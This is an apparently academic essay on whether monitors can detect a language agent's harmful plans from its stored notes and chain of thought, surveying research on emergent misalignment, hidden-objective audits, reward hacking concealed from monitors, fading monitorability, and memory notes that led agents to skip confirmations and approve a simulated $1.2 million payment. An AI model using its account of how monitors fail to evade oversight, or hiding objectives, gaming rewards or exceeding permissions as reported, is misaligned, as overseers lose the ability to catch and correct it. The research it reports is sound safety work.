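Fodor took up the chess example in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and his answer is the best defence of explicit storage. He distinguishes the rules that govern a process of thought from the thoughts that the process works on. The rules may be built into the machinery without being stated, but the thinker must explicitly represent any thought that causes the next one in a chain of reasoning. In computing terms, a program must contain its data but need not contain a statement of its own rules. "Get the queen out early" describes how the chess program operates, so Fodor's theory doesn't require the program to represent it.

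Applying the distinction to a language agent preserves much of what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim. The agent's weights can supply a general leaning but not facts that arose after training. An agent that schemes over several months needs to know what it has already done, whom it has persuaded and where it has put any money. Unless it can recover these facts by observing the world again, it has to read them from text stored earlier. A monitor should therefore find more of a harmful plan the more that plan depends on particular circumstances.

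However, the monitor would find the data, such as "Account opened on 3 March, number ends in 4471", which an honest budget agent would also write. In Fodor's scheme, the leaning that gives this note its harmful role belongs with the rules, which may go unstated. His defence therefore supports the claim that a long-term plan leaves traces in the store, but it doesn't show that those traces would look harmful to someone with no other reason for suspicion.

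In a practical version of this defence, a developer could require the agent to justify each action by citing stored sentences, and block any action without such support. The budget agent would then have to cite something in favour of the 2 percent account. If the family's files mentioned branches, it might truthfully cite "branch within walking distance", so the requirement works better when the store contains few considerations that an agent could use as justification.

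### Tendencies that training put into the weights

Dennett's argument shows that an unwritten tendency is possible. Evidence that language models acquire harmful ones comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole but doesn't mention the hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Emergent misalignment is now the name for this effect, in which narrow training produces harmful behaviour far outside its subject.

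In one variation of the experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model didn't become broadly misaligned, although the code was just as insecure. In another variation, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and its misaligned answers also depended on the phrase. If an agent's stored files contained that phrase, a monitor would probably mistake it for a stray label.

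*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, a subject close to the budget agent's work. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. If the family's agent had run on the original model and its developer had swapped in the fine-tuned version overnight, every stored goal, note and plan would have been the same the next morning. A monitor comparing the files would have found no difference until the new model wrote something.

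For the same reason, nobody can fix the problem by editing the files. In the same experiment, the researchers instead reduced it by changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They found a direction in the original model's activations that corresponds to honesty, and steered the fine-tuned model along it. The share of misaligned answers fell to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method.

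*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers more direct evidence of where the tendency is. A subspace here is a small group of directions in the activations. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7 percent of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. When the researchers removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, none were. When they added the subspace to the activations of a model without this fine-tuning, it began to give misaligned answers, and gave more of them the more strongly they added it. The subspace overlaps with a direction linked to the model's role as an assistant, but removing the subspace still reduced misaligned answers to zero when the researchers excluded that overlap. This suggests that the removal did not work only by damaging the model's general behaviour as an assistant.

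Someone who can only read the store can't run this kind of test, because deleting an influence that no file contains requires access to the network. Even with access, they have to know roughly where to look. These researchers knew because they had produced the misalignment themselves.

Harmful tendencies of this sort may arise without anyone planting them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable themes. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four openly available models. When the researchers directly strengthened single features, previously well-behaved models gave misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched for text matching the responsible features in a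 million web documents from a collection used to train language models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the models had already learned villainous patterns from ordinary text, and fine-tuning strengthened them.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect also occurs in reinforcement learning on reasoning models, not only in training on bad examples. This makes it more relevant to agents, since developers now use that kind of training to produce them. But fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to safety, could reverse the misalignment. The activity of one feature, which the researchers call a toxic persona, sometimes showed that training was going wrong before the model's sampled answers did.

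It is hard to say how far these results apply to a given agent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, although a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but its cause as unsettled. Some researchers attribute it to a latent persona, others to the intent that the training data implies, and others to the training process itself. The paper also cites evidence that scores shift substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to grade the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A figure such as 40.7 percent is therefore best compared with other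 figures from the same experiment.

The experiments show that a harmful value can exist without being written down, which is enough to refute completeness, but they don't show that a model can hold such a value and keep it out of everything it writes. A model that tells a stranger that AIs should enslave humans might well write similar sentences into its reflections and plans if it ran an agent, and a weak monitor would flag them there.

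### Audits for hidden objectives

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the concealed case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which are networks that grade a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They first trained it on invented documents that claimed reward models have certain flaws, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these flaws, and it then exploited some others that it had only read about. It added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

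Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues also recount. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, examining features and trying to trick the model into revealing its objective. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

Suppose this model had planned a family's dinners as a language agent. Its goal file might have read "Plan healthy meals for the week", and its store would have filled up with recipes. An attentive reader might have noticed the chocolate, but would have had little chance of guessing that the model added it to satisfy a grader that wasn't present. The training documents did explain the behaviour. The company that trained a model may have those documents, but an agent's store doesn't contain them.

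One model and four teams are too few to support much generalisation, and human auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces the teams with the automated investigator described above, and the single model with 56. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, which include subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. They trained some models on transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained all of them not to confess.

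During the audits, each model received a short standing instruction that it was PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, both invented names. This instruction is the experiment's closest equivalent to an agent's persona file, and it does not mention the behaviour. A monitor that read only this text would have found no evidence of the behaviour in any of the 56 cases.

The investigator could talk with the model and then made ten guesses. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Even with this generous scoring, the investigator succeeded in only 35.5 percent of audits with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than in a chat format. Tools that examined the network's activations did less well, and one that steered the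 model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, because models then often reported faults they didn't have.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it found 51.3 percent of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 percent in the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations. The hardest group's training against confession had also explicitly penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Agents also learn much of what they do from examples and scored attempts, so the hardest group may be the better guide to them, although nobody knows which kind of training best matches that of future models.

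A store that kept raw logs would have helped detect some of these behaviours. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary answers, and the investigator found them reliably just by talking to the models. Another behaviour is hard-coding the expected results so that code passes the given tests, then presenting the code as a complete solution. A raw log would contain the fake solution, whereas a condensed note would probably record only that all tests passed.

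The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers is harder to see, even in a complete log. Each piece of positive feedback could be sincere, and the pattern appears only when someone sorts the feedback by the recipient's employer. The investigator rarely identified the favouritism through conversation alone. After it gained a tool that makes the audited model write the user's side of a conversation, it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The models produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the models treated people from different companies.

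Behaviours that arise on their own could be harder to find than these. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each one through narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. They warn that concerning behaviours in other models may emerge more diffusely. An auditor of a real agent also wouldn't know in advance whether there was anything to find.

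## The view that reading works only while the agent must think in text

On a third view of monitoring, text is good evidence about a harmful plan if the plan is too hard to devise without writing the steps out, and weak evidence otherwise. The models in AuditBench could act on their hidden behaviours without working anything out. Giving one company's researchers kinder feedback takes no planning, and the budget agent needs no calculation to pick its favoured bank. But to move 5,000 euros of the family's savings without their noticing, the agent would have to work out which statements they read, when each bill falls due and how much money could be missing on a given day. People who hold this view also warn that agents could come to need writing for fewer tasks.

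### Why a hard task forces reasoning into text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers have computed for this token and earlier ones, but a result that appears near the top cannot go back down. To keep working on it, the model has to write a token that expresses it, because that token enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

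This limits how many consecutive steps the model can take without writing. As a simplified illustration, suppose a calculation needs N steps, each depending on the one before, and each of the model's L layers performs one step. The model then needs N/L passes, rounded up, and must hand over a result in text between one pass and the next:

written intermediate results ≥ ⌈N / L⌉ − 1

A model with 100 layers must write down at least nine results during a calculation of 1,000 steps, and none during one of 80 steps. Real models don't divide their work so neatly. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a person could understand the nine results.

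In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the researcher Tomek Korbak combines this limit on layers with the observation that models tend to write their plans down even when they don't need to, and often fail when told to keep a piece of information out of their reasoning. Training can change the habit of writing plans down, but it doesn't remove the limit on layers.

The idea is older than today's reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", in which a language model reasons in text and an overseer checks that text for harm. She saw that this works only if the text is authentic, meaning that the model bases its answer on it. In his "translucent thoughts" hypotheses (2023), Fabien Roger hypothesised that the first dangerous AI systems might do their most important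 reasoning in text that people can largely follow. In July 2025 around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere published a position paper, with Korbak as first author. They described the monitorability of chains of thought, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its text, as a new and fragile opportunity, as the news site TNW (2026) recounts.

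### From passing reasoning to stored plans

These researchers were writing about the chain of thought, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were writing about the store. A similar necessity argument applies to stored text. A chain of thought carries results from one pass through the layers to the next, and a store carries them from one call to the next. In both cases the model needs the text because it has no other easy way to carry the information forward.

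Written reasoning has to include intermediate steps, but a stored note needs only the result, such as "Transfer 180 euros on the 14th".

Training also puts different pressures on chains of thought than on stored notes and plans. OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought, because models learn to make graded text presentable. Notes and plans are part of an agent's ordinary output, which users read and developers reward, so developers probably have less reason to exempt them from grading.

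An agent with a memory tool saves a note by issuing a command, so researchers who divide a model's text into thoughts and actions would count the note as an action. Measurements of how well a monitor can read thoughts therefore don't apply to stored notes. The closest comparison is a monitor that sees only actions, though that monitor also sees the agent's other commands and their results. The one advantage of stored notes is that experimenters can easily edit them and rerun the agent, as they did in several later experiments.

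### Tests with planted hints

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, is the best-known early test of faithfulness. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks, with a cue towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned them and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

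Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reported that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4's explanations were faithful, because if a cue no longer changes the answer, the test cannot show whether the model would mention a cue that did change it.

In April 2025 Anthropic's researchers planted hints in questions for two reasoning models and checked how often each model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In a further experiment, they rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often invented a justification for the answer without mentioning the hint.

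Written reasoning can still be useful when it leaves out a hint. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. For instance, a hint towards option (C) might lead a model to examine (C) first and find a convincing argument for it. The argument would then help produce the answer, although the text wouldn't show why the model started with (C).

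Following a hint takes almost no computation, so by the necessity argument a model does not need to write the hint down. The hint experiments are therefore compatible with the conditional view, but they also show how much the view does not cover. Anthropic's earlier research also fits this view. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* summarizes two papers that found that models sometimes rely on their written reasoning and sometimes ignore it, depending on the task and model size. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer changed.

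The budget agent's preference for one bank is more like a hint than a hard calculation. If the conditional view is right, the agent's reasoning could look sound every month while the family lost money.

### Reading thoughts and watching actions

The case for reading a model's reasoning is strongest when the reasoning is long and the actions are ambiguous. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Their agents were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, working on coding tasks. A second language model checked the agents' chain of thought for signs of cheating.

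Monitoring the model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Code that makes a test pass might be a cheat or a clumsy but honest solution, and the reasoning can show which. GPT-4o was a good enough monitor even though it is weaker than o3-mini. This directly supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's second premise, that a less capable system can read a more capable one, though GPT-4o was reading temporary reasoning about a coding task, not a stored goal.

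Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, so the agent lost points for reasoning about cheating. An agent can avoid this penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. A little of this training improved the agents' behaviour, but with more of it they went on cheating and stopped revealing their intent. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), warns that penalising "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and hides it.

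This complicates the proposal to grade each plan before an agent acts. Rejecting a plan while the agent is running doesn't change the model's weights, but the rejected and accepted plans are convenient training data. If a developer trained the next model on them, it could learn to write plans that pass, and the monitor would become less informative with each round of training.

### How researchers measure monitorability

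*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) describes three types of test for tracking whether a model's reasoning stays readable. In an intervention test, the experimenters change something in the model's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, they set a problem with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, they independently measure something about the result, such as whether the code cheats, and ask the monitor to predict it.

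They score the monitor with a quantity called g-mean², the product of its recall (the share of harmful cases it flags) and its true negative rate (the share of harmless cases it leaves alone). The second factor is 1 minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that flags 90 percent of harmful cases and 20 percent of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything has perfect recall but scores 0, and random guessing can't average more than 0.25. The score depends on both the monitor and the model, so a stronger monitor can raise it even if the text stays the same. On these tests, longer chains of thought generally made models easier to monitor, and monitors that could read the chains of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions.

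An easier method is to examine the text directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model grade each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). A text can score well on both and still be unfaithful. For example, the models Turpin tested wrote arguments that a reader could follow but that led to the wrong answer.

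### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the detailed results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI ran the tests by Guan and colleagues with Sol as the monitor and varied what Sol could read.

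| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. In a few tests, the gap remained even when the two models wrote equally long texts. In one, a planted patient opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra's reasoning presented the answer as if the model had reached it independently. Turpin and colleagues had found a similar effect in far weaker models.

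The higher score in the second row matters most for stored notes, but only part of it is a real improvement. In two tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the planted influence more often than Sol's. OpenAI attributes much of the remaining gain to other causes, including mistakes the monitor made about Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. It rated each problem's difficulty by how long a person needs to solve it. Astra had about a 50% success rate on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, the previous model, which is more than an eightfold increase. AISI cautions that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems appeared in Astra's training data.

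AISI also tested how well the models could control the form of their reasoning. Astra followed instructions about it in 93 percent of samples and Sol in 48 percent. Six months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had treated the lack of such control as reassuring, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase when asked is unlikely to be able to keep a plan out of it. Astra can usually control the form of its reasoning, so that reassurance is out of date.

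OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning when testers push them to. It also says Astra respects security and safety restrictions more reliably than Sol.

The same tests provide the best recent evidence for the necessity argument. OpenAI gave Astra side tasks to hide from the monitor, using mathematics problems that the model needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor with access to everything always detected the work. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide reasoning it depends on inside unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. So the argument still seems to hold for hard tasks, but far fewer tasks are hard for Astra than for Sol.

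In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He adds that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both the model's reasoning and its actions.

One result from AISI suggests that reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra read records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the decline, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. Another possible cause is that a reassuring account of an action persuades the model that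 reads it, as Herd feared would happen in reviews of plans. Baker and colleagues found that the extra text helped the monitor in coding tasks, so its effect seems to depend on which model wrote it and which model reads it.

### What could end readability

Training on the text is the best understood threat. Developers can avoid it, but they sometimes do it by mistake. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

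A model's reasoning may become somewhat less readable even if the developer never grades it. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning. A follow-up study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

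Reasoning in a form other than text would remove the limit that the necessity argument depends on. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs a token through the same layers more than once. In the simplified formula, a model with 100 layers that loops four times can take 400 steps per pass. The calculation of 1,000 steps then needs only two written results, where it used to need nine. (These numbers are for illustration and don't describe Astra.)

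Looping a few times raises the limit on unwritten reasoning but does not remove it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that Astra has no hidden memory that grows without bound over a response. It adds that OpenAI has probably kept the number of loops low enough that Astra's unwritten reasoning isn't much deeper than that of existing models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had offered a similar reassurance. Many of the safety researchers Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

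A cap on loops may not be enough. A transformer keeps the numbers it has computed for earlier tokens in a cache. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that in some looped designs, early layers could read cached numbers that late layers produced, so results could return to the early layers without becoming words. The model would still have to write tokens to gain time, but they could be filler. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without verbalising it. The measure is meant to make such differences between designs visible, and is part of a proposal that companies disclose this kind of information.

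The third threat requires no change of design or policy, because models can do more tasks without writing as they improve. OpenAI's follow-up study found that models which are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Developers first train a model to predict text better, so ordinary progress reduces how much of its reasoning a monitor can read. Competition mathematics is an imperfect guide to scheming, and AISI's figure of 30.9 minutes does not mean that Astra could plan a half-hour fraud without writing. But if the budget agent could work out how to move the 5,000 euros without writing anything, a monitor would have no reasoning to read.

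An agent's stored goals and plans would be less affected if the agent stopped reasoning in text. Being able to reason more without writing it down does not give a model a memory that lasts from one call to the next, so the agent could still need written notes. However, those notes would look innocent without the written reasoning.

By December 2026 the institute's overall assessment, in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), was that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Some researchers think that training can restore them. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. It uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. They measure informativeness as mutual information, which is the amount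 by which reading the reasoning C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before reading C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left after reading it. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor, for example by compressing it or by optimizing it against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

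Text can score well on this measure by predicting the output, even if it doesn't give the reason for it. Suppose the budget agent is equally likely to choose either of two accounts, which is one bit of uncertainty. The sentence "I will use the 2 percent account" removes that uncertainty and gets the maximum score, but doesn't explain why the agent prefers that bank. If the sentence appeared before the transfer, a monitor could still use it to compare the two interest rates and stop the payment.

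## Whether stored notes drive what an agent does

In 2026 two groups of researchers tested whether an agent's notes affect what it does, and their findings seem to conflict. In one study, an agent team did almost as well at household tasks after the researchers replaced its notes with punctuation marks. In the other, a note from a routine clean-up led an agent to approve a simulated $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

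### Replacing notes with filler

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examines four published designs for agents that improve by reusing stored experience while the model's weights stay fixed. ExpeL collects its experience in advance and gives the model both raw logs of successful attempts and condensed notes. Dynamic Cheatsheet also uses both, but updates its store after each task. G-Memory shares both among a team of agents. ReasoningBank supplies only condensed notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice.

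The researchers altered the raw logs by emptying them, shuffling their steps or replacing them with logs of unrelated tasks. They altered the condensed notes by emptying them, corrupting some of the words, or replacing them with notes on an unrelated subject or with filler. One original note for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, was advice to look up exact names to avoid confusing people with similar names. The unrelated version read "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", and the filler was a row of asterisks, dots and dollar signs.

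The researchers counted an agent as faithful to the text if altering the text changed the agent's behaviour. They mostly measured behaviour by the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

| Task | Model | Nothing altered | Raw logs altered | Condensed notes altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Qwen3-235B | 78.4 | 47.8 | 77.6 |
| Questions that combine several facts (2WikiMultiHopQA) | Qwen3-32B | 62 | 63–65 | 63–65 |
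| Same questions | Qwen3-14B | 60 | 55–60 | 56–60 |
| Questions that combine several facts (Musique) | Qwen3-32B | 48 | 43–47 | 44–47 |
| Same questions | Qwen3-14B | 37 | 41–42 | 34–44 |

In the first row, the altered logs came from unrelated tasks and the altered notes were filler. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a house with 134 tasks, so the agents completed one fewer task with the filler notes and 41 fewer with the unrelated logs. GPT-5.2's success rate on these tasks fell by a similar amount, from 75.4 to 47.0 percent, when the researchers shuffled the steps in its raw logs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53 percent of the HotpotQA questions with its notes intact and between 47 and 56 percent with them altered. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

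The researchers give the number of models as 13 in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, but as ten in their description of the set-up. The ten listed there are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. The other three are probably newer models that the researchers added later, such as GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6.

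The agents might have neglected the notes because raw logs were also available. ReasoningBank has no raw logs, so it provides a check on this explanation. On four groups of website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed fewer tasks when the researchers removed its notes entirely. But corrupting the notes, swapping them for unrelated ones or replacing them with filler made little difference, and sometimes slightly improved the results. The researchers suggest that the model benefited from having a block of text in that position, regardless of its content. Performance rose with size across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, but altering condensed notes still had little effect.

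The corruption test is weaker than its name suggests. The researchers describe it as inverting causal relations or replacing verbs, but their printed example only replaces a few words with tags and leaves most of the advice readable. The tests with filler and unrelated notes provide better evidence because they leave the agent no relevant advice to follow.

### Three explanations for the weak effect

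The first explanation is that many condensed notes are vague or misleading. The researchers collected website tasks that an agent completed without notes but failed with them. Sometimes the notes distracted the agent from the user's request, which accounted for 79.2 percent of these failures for Qwen3-32B on the shopping site. Sometimes the agent trusted an assumption in the notes about how a page worked. It also sometimes jumped to a conclusion and skipped a check, which accounted for half of these failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the map site.

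These failures also show that agents sometimes act on their notes. In one example, a user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent considered opening the order to check the details, then cited a stored note against doing so when the total was already visible, and reported that total. The researchers count this run as a failure and the run without notes as a success. The success is doubtful, since the order in that run is dated May 2023 in another of their examples. But the agent skipped the check because of the note, whichever answer was right.

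The second explanation concerns how the model processes its input. The researchers estimated each part's influence from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Condensed notes scored low in every layer of Qwen3-32B, raw logs scored moderately, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers. But the score averages over all the words in each part, so it could miss one influential sentence in a long list of advice.

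The third explanation is that some tasks don't require stored experience. A model that already knows enough to answer a question about Wikipedia gains little from a log of earlier questions. This would explain why altering the raw logs also made little difference to the question tasks in the table, so those rows aren't evidence that agents ignore condensed notes in particular.

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, found a similar gap between the notes agents stored and the moves they made. They had agents of four designs, including ReasoningBank, play three board games repeatedly. In Othello, beginners tend to flip as many discs as they can, which can leave them with few good moves later. Ten of the 11 people who learned a small version of Othello got better at choosing moves in critical positions. The agents stored sound principles, such as keeping many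 moves available, but didn't apply them consistently, and their improvements often disappeared in later games.

Some of the agents' failures in Four in a Row happened because they miscalculated where a piece would land. An agent that tries to follow its note but makes this error gets the same poor result as one that ignores the note, so a note's weak effect on success doesn't prove that the agent ignored it.

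### Notes from harmless chores

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) asked whether a note that an agent wrote during a harmless task would make it behave badly in a later one. The agent wrote every note itself, unlike in studies where an attacker plants malicious text in an agent's memory.

Each experiment began with a scripted session in which the agent did a chore and saved a note with Anthropic's memory tool. The researchers then started a new session, loaded either the note or the raw log of the first session into the model's input, and gave the agent a task that the earlier session should not have affected. They compared the results with runs that had no memory.

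In the first experiment, the chores were 20 small coding operations, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user answered with one of six phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The later tasks were 300 simulated situations. A language model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9. In 200 of the later tasks, inspecting the situation revealed a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. Liang and colleagues called an action unsafe if the agent took it without first asking the user or running the check, whichever the task required.

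Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1 percent of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the kind of task. The chores all involved code, but the notes had about as much effect on tasks from everyday life. The notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run themselves, although the user had only told them to stop asking questions.

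In the payment example, Sonnet 4.6 had deleted some benchmark results and recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A user later asked it to apply month-end payment settings that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified external account. The agent questioned the account in all ten runs without memory, but with the note it applied the settings without comment in all ten.

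A request for speed had a similar effect. When users said "you should prioritize speed here" during a chore, only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the request to that chore. In one later task, Sonnet 4.6 had such a note and received a suggested fix for unreliable logins. It enabled the fix without opening the settings, so it never read that it would let people in without authentication.

### How a permission outgrows its occasion

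Liang and colleagues call the failure a memory trap and distinguish two ways it can happen. Suppose the budget agent asks whether it should cancel an unused film subscription, and the family answers, "Go ahead, no need to check with us." This exchange is the history, H. Its scope, sc(H), is the set of situations in which its lesson is justified, which might include only unused entertainment subscriptions. The agent then writes a note, m, and sc(m) is the set of situations the note's wording covers.

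In write-time overgeneralisation, the note covers situations that the history doesn't justify:

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

The backslash means the first set without the members of the second, and ∅ is the empty set. If the agent writes "Don't ask before cancelling things", the note covers the family's health insurance, which never came up in the conversation.

A third scope, sc_π(m), is the set of situations in which the agent π actually acts on the note. Suppose the agent wrongly acts on it in a situation x, which lies in sc_π(m) but outside sc(H). There are two possible sources of the error:

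x ∈ sc(m): the agent follows a note that is too broad

x ∉ sc(m): the agent applies the note beyond its own wording, which is read-time overgeneralisation

If the note had read "On 3 March the family waived confirmation for the film subscription", it would have kept the original scope. An agent that cancelled the health insurance because of that note would be overgeneralising at read time. A raw log contains the original conversation, so sc(m) = sc(H), and any overgeneralising from it also happens at read time.

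Giving Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 raw logs alone raised their share of unsafe actions to between 10 and 60 percent. In tasks with a single item, condensed notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as raw logs. But in 47 tasks, the agent was asked to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. On these, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83 percent of the time with either kind of memory. Liang and colleagues don't know why batches have this effect.

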